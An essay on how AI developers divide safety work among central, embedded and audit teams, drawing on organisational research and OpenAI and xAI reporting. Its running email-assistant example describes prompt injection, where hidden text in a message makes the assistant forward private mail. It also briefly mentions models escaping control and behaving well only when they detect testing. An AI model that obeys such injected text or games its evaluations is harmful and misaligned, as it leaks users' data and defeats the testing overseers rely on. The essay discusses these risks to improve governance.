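# Integrating AI safety work across engineering, product and policy teams

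## What integrating safety work means, and how it can change only labels

Safety work is meant to find, reduce or control harm from an AI system. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities, building filters against harmful requests, watching how customers use a product, writing the rules of use and responding when something goes wrong. A developer can leave this work to one department or give safety duties to the teams that build, ship and represent the product. The second approach is called integration, whether or not a central safety department remains. Public bodies use a related term, mainstreaming, which comes from gender-equality policy and means making a goal part of every unit's ordinary work.

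Suppose a company moves its safety specialists into its product teams and announces that safety is now everyone's job. For that to be true a year later, engineers who never tested for misuse would have to be spending working hours on it, and launches would have to be delayed or changed because of what those tests found. If the aim was safety, fewer people should also come to harm than would have otherwise. These changes are harder to achieve than new job titles and a new organisation chart, and the executives can be sincere and still see none of them within the year.

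OpenAI made a milder version of this move in July 2026. Its safety teams stayed together but now report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said he wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". He also gave a practical reason in a memo to staff, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026): the company trains models faster and releases them closer together than it used to, which makes safety harder to coordinate. Critics reply, according to The Next Web, that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. Chen and his critics are predicting what will happen the next time safety concerns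 conflict with a launch date, and the new reporting structure is compatible with either prediction.

### Who does what in an ordinary release

One danger for an assistant that reads a customer's email and can send replies is prompt injection. An outsider hides an instruction in a message, and the assistant obeys it and forwards private mail. Companies divide the safety work on such a product among teams differently, but a typical division looks like this.

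| Safety work | Engineering | Product | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Attacks the assistant with hidden instructions and fixes what fails | Decides which failures must hold up the launch | Names the harms that law or company rules require tests for |
| Safeguards | Builds filters and limits what the assistant can reach | Decides whether the user must confirm each message before it goes out | Checks the limits against promises to customers and regulators |
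| Monitoring | Logs the assistant's actions and sets alarms | Follows complaints and odd patterns of use | Sets limits on what staff may read in customers' mail |
| Usage rules | Turns the rules into automatic checks | Puts the rules where customers will see them | Writes the rules and decides doubtful cases |
| Incident response | Switches off the faulty feature and finds the cause | Informs customers and decides when the feature returns | Notifies regulators and answers the press |

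So even a company with a large safety department relies on other teams for much of its safety work, and many of the entries under "Product" are early decisions that no safety specialist makes. In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) repeat a list of the stages of AI development: choosing the business use, design, obtaining data, building, testing, deployment and monitoring. A specialist who first sees the email assistant at the testing stage arrives after someone has decided that it may send email. The case for integration rests mostly on other teams making such decisions early, and it is a reasonable case.

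The difficulty is what each group takes its duty to be. Engineers, as Schiff and colleagues describe them, may feel responsible for the quality and safety of the particular product and expect managers, liability officers or social-responsibility staff to think about wider effects. Managers may see their duty as good products and revenue. The ethicists and social scientists whom the company hired for the purpose may sit in an advisory role "without real say". Each can do the job as they understand it and leave a hole in the middle, which the paper calls the "many hands" problem. Its remedy is a concrete division of labour. Telling everyone that safety is their job is close to the opposite of that, unless somebody goes on to say which part belongs to whom. (The paper reviews earlier research and argues from it. It does not measure how often the hole appears.)

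### Central, embedded and mixed arrangements

There are three basic ways to place safety specialists. A central team works only on safety and has its own manager and budget. In the email case, its members would test the assistant and send the results to the people building it. Embedded specialists sit in a product or engineering team and usually report to its manager. An embedded specialist on the email team would attend its planning meetings and take her tasks from the person who is also responsible for the launch date. A mixed arrangement keeps a central team for some of the work, perhaps the tests for the most dangerous abilities, and puts other specialists in the product teams.

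Where a specialist sits doesn't determine her reporting line, the chain of managers who set her tasks, pay and promotion. She can work beside the email engineers every day while the head of safety decides her bonus. An outsider who knows only where people sit will often misread the arrangement, and insiders can disagree about what to call it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) records that in August 2026 OpenAI disputed a report that it had "disbanded" its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, although both accounts agreed that the work had been assigned to senior staff by subject.

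### Why the chart can change while the work stays the same

Sociologists have studied gaps of this sort for half a century. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organisations have so much formal structure when it seemed to do so little to coordinate work. Researchers kept finding that people broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and made inspection too vague to control anything. These findings conflicted with the standard theory, which held that organisations have departments, programmes and procedures because these coordinate complicated work.

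They argued that organisations set up such departments to gain legitimacy. Laws, courts' ideas of negligence, professional training and public opinion help define what a proper organisation contains. An organisation that lacks an expected department looks careless and may lose its backers, while having the department attracts support and money and makes the organisation more likely to survive, whether or not the department improves the work.

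The expected structure conflicts with daily work because its general rules fit particular cases badly and take time to follow. Meyer and Rowan consider several responses. An organisation can refuse the structure, but then it loses the support that came with it. It can admit that the structure doesn't suit the work, but then it also loses the legitimacy the structure provided. It can promise reform, but that concedes that the present structure is defective. The stable solution is to keep the structure and loosen its connection to the work. The resulting gap between an organisation's formal policy and what its members do is called decoupling.

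The methods are ordinary. Managers delegate to professionals and do not look closely at the results. They state goals as activities, so hospitals "treat, not cure" patients. Performance data are no longer visible, and inspection becomes a ritual. At an AI company, the equivalent might be a product team whose goal is to complete a safety review for every release, while nobody counts how many reviews found anything.

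This can happen without anyone lying. In Meyer and Rowan's account, people assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs, and the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent" and may even lead those colleagues to do good work. Later fieldwork fits this account. In *Faking it or muddling through*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations. They found that firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons, sometimes intentionally and sometimes without anyone planning it. A chief executive's sincerity about safety is therefore a poor test of whether anything has changed.

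It is uncertain how far the theory carries over to AI developers. The 1977 paper is an argument with illustrations, many of them from schools and hospitals, and it ends with hypotheses for others to test. But it does predict where decoupling will occur. An organisation has to control its work closely when customers can easily judge the output, as with cars. If the output is hard to appraise, as with schooling, the organisation can survive on people's confidence in it. An AI developer seems to face both conditions. Customers notice within hours if a model writes bad code, but they can't see the accidents that safety work prevented. If Meyer and Rowan are right, one would expect such a company to manage its product closely and its safety duties loosely, without anyone acting in bad faith.

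Changes that begin as show can still become real, however. *Make Way for the Algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2021) describes a sales organisation introducing an algorithmic technology that some of its staff did not want. Those staff pretended to comply, which unintentionally led to the technology's full implementation. This is a single case about a different kind of change, but it is a reason not to write off a reassignment because its first months are mostly show.

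### When people carry out the policy and it does not work

In the failure described so far, nobody follows the policy. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that attention to this gap between policy and practice had obscured a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends. In means–ends decoupling, people carry out a policy as written, but it does not produce the result the organisation adopted it for.

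They attribute its spread to pressure for accountability. As outsiders ask for more evidence that an organisation does what it promises, a policy that exists only on paper gets harder to sustain. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022), a review of this research, describes the change as a sequence. An organisation adopts a policy symbolically, comes under tighter monitoring, and makes a real effort to implement the policy, but still does not achieve the policy's goal. One of the review's examples is the UK police service, which adopted part-time working and saw only a marginal rise in part-time posts.

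Jabbouri and colleagues also say that the older gap, between policy and practice, has become less likely in modern organisations. I would treat this with some doubt for safety duties inside an AI company, because the claim depends on outsiders who monitor and evaluate. An outsider who can read a published safety policy usually cannot see whether a product manager opened the test results before approving a launch. Both gaps seem possible in such a company.

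Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argued that the means–ends gap prevails where practices, causes and performance are hard to understand. He was writing about sustainability standards, but his argument gives another reason to expect a wide gap in AI safety. AI developers often cannot tell whether a new round of tests resembles what attackers will try.

Bromley and Powell also argued that organisations monitor and evaluate more when they cannot easily tell whether their practices serve their goals. They then tend to develop more complex internal structures, reform continually, and let resources drift away from the core goal. A product team that spends Thursdays filling in safety forms may have less time to find faults than it had before the reform. On this view, repeated reorganisation is weak evidence of progress, because an organisation that cannot tell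 whether its last reorganisation worked would also keep reorganising.

### Four possible results of a reassignment

Together, the two gaps give four possible outcomes of reassigning safety duties. Here is the email assistant a year after its company moved the specialists into the product team.

1. Nothing changes but names: the specialist who used to test the assistant for the central team runs the same tests under a new title, and her new colleagues work as they did before.
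2. Activity changes but decisions do not: the product engineers now attack the assistant with hidden instructions every week and write up the failures, and each version ships on its planned date with the failures still in it.
3. Decisions change but harm does not: the product manager holds back two versions until they pass the tests, but attackers use tricks that the tests do not include, and customers lose as much private mail as before.
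4. Harm falls: fewer customers lose private mail than would have done under the old arrangement, because the team found and closed the routes that attackers were using.

A company whose reassignment changed only names has not put its policy into practice. If decisions changed but the harm stayed the same, the company carried out the policy without achieving its purpose. The case of more tests and unchanged launches is less clear, because it depends on what the company promised. If the policy said that engineers would run tests, the company has carried it out, but the policy has failed to achieve its purpose. If the policy said that safety would shape launches, the company has not carried it out. Chen's stated aim for OpenAI was of this second, more demanding kind, so more testing alone would not meet it. It helps to make such wording precise early, before anyone has a reason to reinterpret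 it.

One change on this list does not always lead to the next. Harm can fall for reasons unrelated to who reports to whom, such as a newer model resisting hidden instructions better. Things can also get worse at any point on the list. For example, the specialist's new manager may fill her week with ordinary product work, so that the company does less testing than when it had a department for it. Evidence also gets scarcer further down the list. Anyone with the staff directory can see a change of names, but showing that harm has fallen requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Companies will be tempted to stop at activity, which is easy to count. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024), a study of corporate social responsibility, urges researchers in that field to examine how companies' activities affect the environment and society, as well as whether companies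 implement them.

### A central team can be a label too

Keeping a safety department is not necessarily the safe course, because the department can also be only a label. Meyer and Rowan included safety departments among their examples of structure that organisations adopt for legitimacy, alongside No Smoking signs, which building owners need "regardless of their enforcement" to avoid a charge of negligence. They also observed that accountants assign a value to safety departments whether or not the departments contribute measurably to anything the organisation produces.

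The same four results are possible with a central team. It can exist only as a name on the organization chart. It can test every model and write long reports, while the company launches without waiting for them. The Next Web describes this weakness as warnings that "go to be filed rather than acted on". It can also delay launches over the wrong dangers. A team like this may contribute very little, so a company may lose little by dissolving it.

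Elon Musk has made roughly this argument about his own company, xAI. After its safety team left, he answered that safety teams are powerless and exist to reassure outsiders, and that at xAI "everyone's job is safety", according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a severe critic of Musk. A former employee said, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company," as quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. One unnamed former employee's account proves little alone. But even if Musk is right about safety teams elsewhere, his own engineers could still be doing no safety work. To show otherwise, he would need something like a release that changed because an engineer tested it and objected. His reply, as Mowshowitz reports it, did not address the claim that staff pushed everything straight into production.

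## Recording what teams do before duties are reassigned

To tell a year later whether reassigning duties changed anything, a company needs a baseline description of how its teams handled safety beforehand. Without one, it will count renamed work as new.

In the email assistant example, a specialist in the central team spends 30 hours attacking each version with hidden instructions. Two engineers on the product team worry about the same problem and spend another 10 hours on it between them, in the evenings. The company then moves the specialist into the product team and makes the engineers' testing part of their jobs. The assistant still gets 40 hours of testing per version, but the product team's recorded safety hours rise from zero to 40. Even a manager who counts the central team's earlier hours finds a rise of a third, from 30 hours to 40, because nobody recorded the engineers' evening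 work.

Missing records can also hide a drop in testing. If the engineers stop their unrecorded evening work once a specialist joins them, testing falls from 40 hours to 30, but the timesheets show no change.

Before announcing a change in duties, a company should record what its teams do, because any later before-and-after comparison will be only as good as that record. Asking people afterwards is a weak substitute. The managers who ordered the change would like the old arrangement to have been bad, while the specialists who lost their department would like it to have been good, and both can misremember it without being dishonest.

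### Following findings through recent releases

A company can learn what actually happens to safety findings by picking real ones and following them, since its policies describe only what should happen. A finding here is any observation, by anyone, that a product could harm someone.

1. Choose releases by date, for example the last six, including small updates and anything the company cancelled. If staff choose, they will tend to pick the releases they remember, which are often the ones with a fight.
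2. Collect the findings for each release from test reports, bug trackers, launch reviews, complaints and chat messages. Then ask the people who built it what worried them that never reached any of these.
3. Trace each finding to a decision: whom the finder told, who decided, when, and on what evidence. If nobody decided, write that down.
4. Note who did the work, how many hours it took, and whether those hours were part of the person's job.
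5. Note the authority behind the decision. Perhaps the finder could have delayed the release herself, or could take her objection to someone who could. Perhaps she had to talk a colleague round.
6. Record what changed in the product, such as a line of code, a default setting, a usage rule or the launch date. Check this in the product, because meeting notes often record intentions.
7. Work backwards from trouble. For each incident or complaint after release, look for an earlier finding. Where there is none, nobody saw the hazard coming, and the other steps would have missed it too.

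For the email assistant, four entries might look like this (the details are invented).

| Finding | Who found it, and in what hours | Who decided, and by what right | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a message makes the assistant forward mail | Central specialist, 12 paid hours | Product manager; the specialist could only advise | The launch went ahead and a filter followed three weeks later |
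| The assistant replies to every recipient by default | Product designer, one hour of ordinary design work | The designer herself | A safer default, before launch |
| The assistant reads mail marked confidential | Engineer, two evenings | Nobody; the manager she told changed jobs | Nothing |
| Recipients can't tell which messages the assistant wrote | Support staff, after launch | Head of policy, under a company rule on disclosure | A label on each message |

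The designer's entry is easy to leave out because nobody involved would have called it safety work. But it records the kind of work integration is supposed to produce, and that work was happening before any reorganisation. A company that overlooks such cases will later credit the reorganisation with them. The engineer's entry shows unpaid work that led to no decision. After a successful reassignment, there should be fewer entries like hers, and a finding like the specialist's should delay the launch.

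Six releases are too few for statistical analysis, but they should be enough to find out whether anyone outside the central team tests for misuse and whether a finding has ever changed a launch date.

*An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes an assessment close to this. Researchers at Stanford and staff of the luxury group LVMH, who make up five of the nine authors, spent a year from June 2024 examining AI practices in a multinational with more than 50 business units. They began with interviews, but midway through they switched to asking for written answers first and using interviews to clarify them, which let them include more people in more places. They checked what people told them against workflow documents, policies and descriptions of individual models. They found that staff were more open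 when the exercise looked like learning than when it sounded like "what did you do wrong?"

The researchers had no access to the systems' code or data, so they could describe practices but could not verify how those practices affected a product. A company recording its own baseline can and should look at the code. It may find it harder to get candid answers, since the person asking the questions could be the respondent's manager next year.

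### Who does the work, and in whose time

Researchers have studied practices inside companies often enough to give a fair idea of what a baseline will show. Most of them studied responsible AI (RAI), the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability in AI products. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies published up to August 2025. They started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases by keyword, then followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They included a study only if its researchers had engaged with people working in industry, for example through interviews, surveys or workshops. They read all 161 studies without help from generative AI and sorted the findings into themes.

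The review describes a shift from individual advocates to formal roles. In the earlier studies, developers found bias in their models "by happenstance" or began checking for it after "water cooler conversations". Studies since 2023 more often describe RAI engineers, ethics specialists and policy analysts with set duties, and some describe routine fairness tests.

Two older studies describe the starting point in more detail. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) combined fieldwork with 17 interviews at companies with more than 1,000 employees. It describes "ethics owners", people whose job or personal mission was to deal with ethics at their company. In corporate usage, an owner oversees a matter across several divisions but is not solely responsible for it. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organisations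 in late 2019. Fourteen of them worked only on responsible AI. Eleven did it on top of their official jobs, and volunteers struggled to get credit for it in performance evaluations. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release.

The example of engineers working unrecorded evenings is therefore realistic. A baseline that relied on job descriptions would have missed the work of 11 of those 26 people. Formal roles have probably made this less common since then, but Deng and colleagues still report understaffed teams whose members take on duties outside their roles to keep the work going, and burn out.

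The shift itself is somewhat uncertain. The early and late studies mostly covered different people at different companies, so part of the change could come from whom the researchers happened to reach. For one study in the review, Emmanuelle Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. This supports the direction of the change, but neither their impressions nor new job titles can establish how many more hours anyone spent on AI ethics.

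### Authority that depends on persuasion

A person can have the title and the time to do the work and still be unable to change a product. People interviewed by Metcalf and colleagues disagreed about whether an ethics owner should report to, for example, a chief technical officer or someone who deals more with the outside world, such as the chief executive or general counsel. One of them, in a research department, said the job included negotiating for the power to approve a project, which the title did not settle.

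Several practitioners told Rakova and colleagues that coworkers listened to their concerns because of their seniority. A data scientist who volunteered with an RAI team described seeing ethical problems while more senior people, who did not welcome scrutiny, made the decisions. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), a qualitative study of AI ethics workers at technology companies, reports much the same. With little formal structure to support them, these workers relied on influence and personal charisma to persuade organisations that put products and product metrics first. They often did so at high personal risk, which may be greater for people from marginalised groups.

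This is why the baseline needs a separate column for authority. If a well-liked specialist has persuaded three product managers to fix their products, a record of outcomes alone makes the old arrangement look healthy. If the company then moves her to another team or she resigns, the fixes stop, and the organisation chart doesn't show why.

Rakova and colleagues sorted what they heard into common, emerging and hoped-for practice, which makes a convenient list to hold a company against:

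- Commonly, organisations acted after bad press or legal pressure, and work fell through the cracks because nobody knew whose job it was.
- A few had begun to review systems before anything went wrong. Their staff could take problems up to management, and some had internal review boards or RAI specialists inside product groups.
- Most interviewees hoped for compulsory RAI reviews before the release of new features. At a workshop the researchers ran afterwards, several groups of participants wanted a veto over whole systems that other considerations could not override.

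The last of these are wishes, and the study has no evidence on how well they would work. Not every emerging practice led towards them. Some organisations had built formal processes with incentives so rigid that they discouraged people from dealing with the problems they found.

A study of a multinational by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues suggests that persuasion still mattered in 2025. The company's charter of AI principles formally applied to every unit, but during 2024 the company was still building a central system for checking compliance. How far units adopted the guidance depended heavily on internal relationships and on whether they had a local enthusiast. Some units tested their models for fairness, while others looked only at performance. There was often no single route for escalating an unresolved objection about a high-risk project to someone with more authority, and one unit might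 deal with an incident without the others learning from it. Practice looked more consistent where the company had clearly defined responsibilities. This is one company, in businesses such as retail and hospitality, and its typical systems recommended products or forecast sales. A small AI developer may find it easier to agree on an escalation route, but it may not have one.

### How far the work reaches the product

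More than 120 of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, or about three-quarters, report that companies often do not give responsible AI (RAI) work priority over other AI development. RAI staff work to schedules and budgets set by model developers or product teams, so they test for bias superficially. Managers assign software engineers to the core model rather than to RAI work. People who argue for RAI work that would cost money or delay a launch often meet resistance from their superiors.

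However, the figure counts papers, so we can't use it to estimate what share of companies behave this way. Several papers may describe the same employer, and they go back to 2019, so we can't learn much from the total about whether the problem has eased. But the complaint appears in the review's papers from 2024 and 2025 as well as in its earliest ones, which would be odd if formal roles had solved the problem.

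Deng and colleagues also report more than 120 papers on a different problem, that people who do RAI work often lack the expertise for it. In one study, practitioners trying to remove bias against women from a model deleted or ignored the data on sex, which generally fails because other data can act as a proxy for it. In another, many practitioners applied every fairness measure a toolkit offered without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to justify the model. A timesheet would record both as hours of fairness work, so anyone planning to hand safety tests to product engineers should also want to know, before the handover, how often the current testers find a real problem.

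Incentives may have changed slightly. In 2019, the meetings of ethics owners that Metcalf and colleagues attended nearly always turned to how hard it was to get a measure of ethics into annual personnel reviews. One owner complained that employees were rewarded for revenue, launches and clicks. By 2024 and 2025, according to Deng and colleagues, good documentation of model evaluations had become part of some practitioners' performance targets. The review cites only two studies for this, so the practice may not be widespread. The targets are also for documentation, which practitioners in other studies worry turns into a compliance exercise.

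Much of this research covers awareness, roles, tools and the obstacles people face, but little of it follows a safety finding through to a change in the product. A company will mostly have to rely on its own records to fill in the last column of the table.

### Complaints and conduct

Most of the evidence so far comes from what people told researchers. Of the studies in Deng and colleagues' review, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some overlap. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work and questions them there, and only two ran controlled experiments. A sceptical executive could object that these studies record what people complain about rather than what they do. People who care about ethics volunteer to be interviewed and recommend friends who share their views, and nearly everyone in a large company thinks their own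 department should have more staff.

Rakova and colleagues found interviewees by asking earlier ones for names. They recorded only 11 of the 26 conversations and relied on notes for the rest. No interviewee had to show that a rejected proposal was good, and the product manager who rejected it may have had excellent reasons.

But the objection is stronger against "The leadership doesn't care," which is a guess about other people's motives, than against "I did this outside my official job," which describes the speaker's own conduct and would be an odd thing to invent. A taste for complaining also doesn't explain why later interviewees, answering the same kinds of questions, described better routines and firmer roles, though they may have had the opposite bias. Someone with "responsible AI" in her job title has reason to describe her work as professional. In the multinational, Jafari Meimandi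 and colleagues checked people's accounts against documents and still reported uneven practice.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) also provides a little direct observation. It tested, against a comparison group, whether memorable stories about AI harms would engage practitioners who were not already advocates for RAI. Three people in the comparison group came from organisations with compulsory harm assessments, governance teams and formal reviews, yet they named only surface-level harms and routine remedies when they worked through an assessment. One asked, "Okay, is this the end of it?" The organisation had supplied the process, and the person went through it without much thought and without complaining about a lack of support. Three people in a research session prove very little, but the field needs more evidence of this kind.

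Interviews seem good for identifying what to measure but poor for measuring it. They revealed the unpaid hours, which no timesheet would have shown, but they can't establish how common such hours are or what share of findings managers override. A baseline should use interviews to decide what to count, then take the counts from records.

Most participants in the research worked in Western countries, and only nine of the 161 papers included anyone from Asia. The review gives inconsistent figures for the share of papers with participants from the United States, about 80% in one place and 38% in another. All nine reviewers have published papers of the kind they were reviewing, so they know the field unusually well but were partly judging their own work. Five of them also work at Microsoft Research, part of a large AI company, though the findings are not flattering to such companies, which is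 some reassurance.

### From responsible AI to catastrophic risk

Much of this research concerns bias, explanation and privacy in predictive systems, such as models that screen job applicants. Developers of the most capable general models also worry about catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill a great many people or escaping its developer's control. Deng and colleagues say they do not know whether findings about documentation, accountability, expertise and organisational pressure carry over to the development of these general models. They name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that researchers should study next.

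Some of the review's findings about responsible AI (RAI) work very likely apply to AI safety too. Testing for dangerous abilities takes hours from people who could be improving the model, and the results may arrive a week before a planned launch. These problems don't depend on the kind of harm, and neither do unclear ownership or specialists who can only advise. The review also finds that startups have more trouble than large firms making room for RAI work, because they are moving fast and fighting to survive. One could reasonably expect a similar effect among developers racing each other.

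People who test for catastrophic risk may have higher status than the RAI staff in these studies, who were often few and short of engineers. They may be sought-after researchers whose employer has published a frontier safety framework, a set of rules on which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it does when a model has them. These researchers may start with more authority than an ethics owner had in 2019, but the rules may still leave the decision to the same executives as before. The baseline should record whether the researchers had more authority in actual cases or the executives still decided.

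The sources of pressure also differ. Rakova and colleagues found that damaging press coverage was among the most common reasons for a company to act, and some practitioners won arguments by asking what would happen if the investigative news outlet ProPublica found out. That tactic depends on failures that journalists can find and readers can understand. A biased hiring tool regularly produces such failures, but the catastrophes that safety testing is meant to prevent should, with luck, never happen. The people who do this testing therefore depend more on near misses and on colleagues who are willing to act on a test result alone.

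The procedure needs two changes for this kind of work. First, the baseline should include recent training runs and internal uses as well as product releases, and trace findings from all of them in the same way. A model can do damage while its developer is still training it, testing it or using it internally, so a baseline built only on product releases would leave out some of the most important decisions. Second, the person recording the baseline may need access to restricted information. A developer may limit the details of a test for, say, help with biological weapons to a handful of people, and the recorder will have to be one of them or accept a summary from the team whose work she is describing.

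## Deciding which safety work stays central

Once a company knows who does its safety work, it can decide which of that work to move. The jobs may not all belong in one place, whether that is a separate safety department or the product teams, because some have little in common. On the email assistant, for example, one person tests whether the underlying model could help somebody make a biological weapon, while another answers the phone when a customer's private mail has leaked.

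Some kinds of safety work require daily knowledge of the product, while others require expertise that only a few people in the company have. Some should produce consistent answers across products, and some should not depend on a launch date. The table compares seven kinds of safety work on these four points, based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Safety work | Closeness to the product | Scarce expertise | Consistency across products | Independence from the launch date |
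|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | Matters little, since many products share a model | Matters a great deal | Matters a great deal | Matters a great deal |
| Safeguards | Matters a great deal | Matters for the hardest attacks | Matters for shared filters | Matters for judging them, less for building them |
| Monitoring | Matters for recognising odd use | Matters somewhat | Matters, since attackers move between products | Matters little after launch |
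| Usage policy | Matters in doubtful cases | Matters for law | Matters a great deal | Matters when a rule would block a feature |
| Incident response | Matters most in the first hours | Matters in serious cases | Matters for telling regulators | Matters for the inquiry afterwards |
| Research | Matters little | Matters a great deal | Matters little | Matters, since deadlines crowd it out |
| Final judgement on release | Matters for the facts | Matters somewhat | Matters a great deal | Matters a great deal |

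Testing for dangerous capabilities belongs in a central team by nearly every criterion. A company may have only a few people who can judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work, and their conclusion will be much the same whether customers use the model through an email assistant or a search box.

Other rows combine jobs that a company can separate. The email engineers are the best people to build a filter against hidden instructions, because they know what the assistant can reach, but they are poor judges of whether their own filter is good enough to launch. When mail leaks, the company first needs someone who can switch the feature off, and a month later it needs an inquiry by someone who didn't build it. If an attacker tries the same trick on the email assistant and the calendar assistant, each team may dismiss the attempt it sees, so somebody has to read both logs.

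### The case for embedding

Embedding specialists gives them influence early in the work. Mark Chen wanted this for OpenAI's safety teams in July 2026, and The Next Web contrasts it with a final checkpoint before launch.

Embedded specialists also know more about the product than central reviewers do. A specialist on the email team hears at lunch that her colleagues plan to let the assistant open attachments, and she knows which of 40 open warnings concern a feature that customers use. A central reviewer with a 12-page summary knows neither. The specialist can also ask her colleagues in person why a fault hasn't been fixed. When the reviewer finds a fault, her report goes to people who have never met her and may have no duty to answer it.

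Defenders of a central team can reply that a specialist can sit with the email team and still report to the head of safety. This arrangement probably preserves most of the specialist's early influence, but perhaps not all of it, because a team that sees her as somebody else's inspector may stop telling her things in casual conversation.

### The case for separation

Suppose the embedded specialist finds, four days before launch, that one hidden instruction in 200 still gets through. The product manager has promised a date, and he will write her next performance review. She can please him without lying by rating the finding "medium" instead of "high", and there are usually respectable reasons for "medium". His power over her pay and promotion may influence her rating without either of them noticing.

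People who favour embedding can answer that a central team only shifts this pressure to the head of safety, who works for a chief executive who also wants the launch. How much this matters depends on the company. A chief executive with 20 products loses little if one slips by a week, so a central team can usually delay the email assistant. At a developer whose year depends on one flagship model, the chief executive may care about the date more than any product manager does. A head of safety who answers only to that chief executive is hardly more independent than the embedded specialist, so a separate team won't help much unless it also answers to the board or someone outside the company.

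### The three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies have an established way of dividing such duties, called the three lines of defence, which became popular after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how an AI company could apply it.

1. The first line builds the product and manages its risks. For the email assistant, responsibility would start with the manager in charge of it, and in a research laboratory with the lead of each project. These people look for possible harms, estimate their likelihood and severity, and reduce them, for example by retraining the model or restricting access. Responsibility then rises through middle managers to an executive such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advises against splitting it between executives, which can dilute it.
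2. The second line helps the first and also challenges it. Risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff write procedures, train engineers, advise on the law and check whether the first line's measures work. A chief risk officer answers for the whole process.
3. The third line is internal audit, a unit that examines the work of the other two and reports to the board of directors instead of to management. Its staff might hire outside attackers to see whether everyone else missed a risk, or look for ways round a company policy.

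It isn't obvious where an AI developer's safety researchers fit. Schuett thought companies should generally avoid giving second-line duties to technical safety, ethics and policy teams, because such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. He wrote this before developers began publishing frontier safety frameworks, under which a launch can depend on a safety team's test results. A team that can hold up a launch is doing second-line work, regardless of its title. If it also built the safeguards, it is checking its own work.

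Critics of the model object that each line can rely on the others. Schuett quotes two of its historians: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". In the email case, the engineers might run only a quick test because they know that reviewers will look at the product. The reviewers then check that the test report is in order, and the auditor confirms that both groups signed. Everyone has followed the procedure without seriously attacking the assistant. Critics add that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it.

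Schuett replies that such faults come mostly from how companies apply the model. He also argues that, for catastrophic risks, too much overlap is better than a gap. This answers the complaint that three lines are expensive, but not really the complaint that overlap makes people careless. A company can better address the second problem by giving each line a different task. If the reviewers run their own attacks and the auditors repeat a few of them, neither can rely only on the previous group's report.

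There is little evidence that the model works, and Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces harm. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. But its popularity doesn't show that it works, since organisations may have adopted it because financial regulators recommended it.

### What internal auditors would add

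*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues for the third line, internal audit, in particular. A board can replace the chief executive, but its outside directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. The chief risk officer reports to the board on how much risk the company is running, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust those reports.

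That second opinion is valuable because a developer's tests can mislead in ways that its testers are badly placed to notice. They may never have tested for a particular ability, or their laboratory results may not carry over to real use. Those testing a model during training are often also building it and want to finish. At some point, a model might also behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Auditors could ask how the company chose its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and dispute generous readings. They could also check whether the company follows its own frontier safety framework, since a pause is so costly that the staff involved have strong reasons to conclude that their safeguards are adequate.

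Schuett admits that audits add delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks an audit could have added weeks or months. Senior managers also find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent, and few people understand both auditing and AI. He cites a worry from financial auditing that the appearance of being audited may do more for a company's legitimacy than the auditors' actual work. Meyer and Rowan described the same problem, which can affect a third line as easily as a safety department.

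Schuett concludes that the benefits outweigh these costs, which is plausible but rests on argument, and the evidence from other industries is suggestive at best. In a survey of chief auditors at 37 multinationals in Germany, which he cites in his earlier article, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units, but managers who have just been through an audit may want to believe that it helped.

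A developer starting an audit unit has to decide what to audit first. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's decision-making. Audits of the model give the most direct information about dangerous abilities, but they need the scarcest experts, delay releases and go out of date fastest, as people invent new attacks. Audits of decision-making are cheaper and stay valid longer, because companies change their committees less often than their models. The auditors might therefore sensibly start by checking whether anyone launched a product after a failed test, and on whose authority, which they could do without understanding the test.

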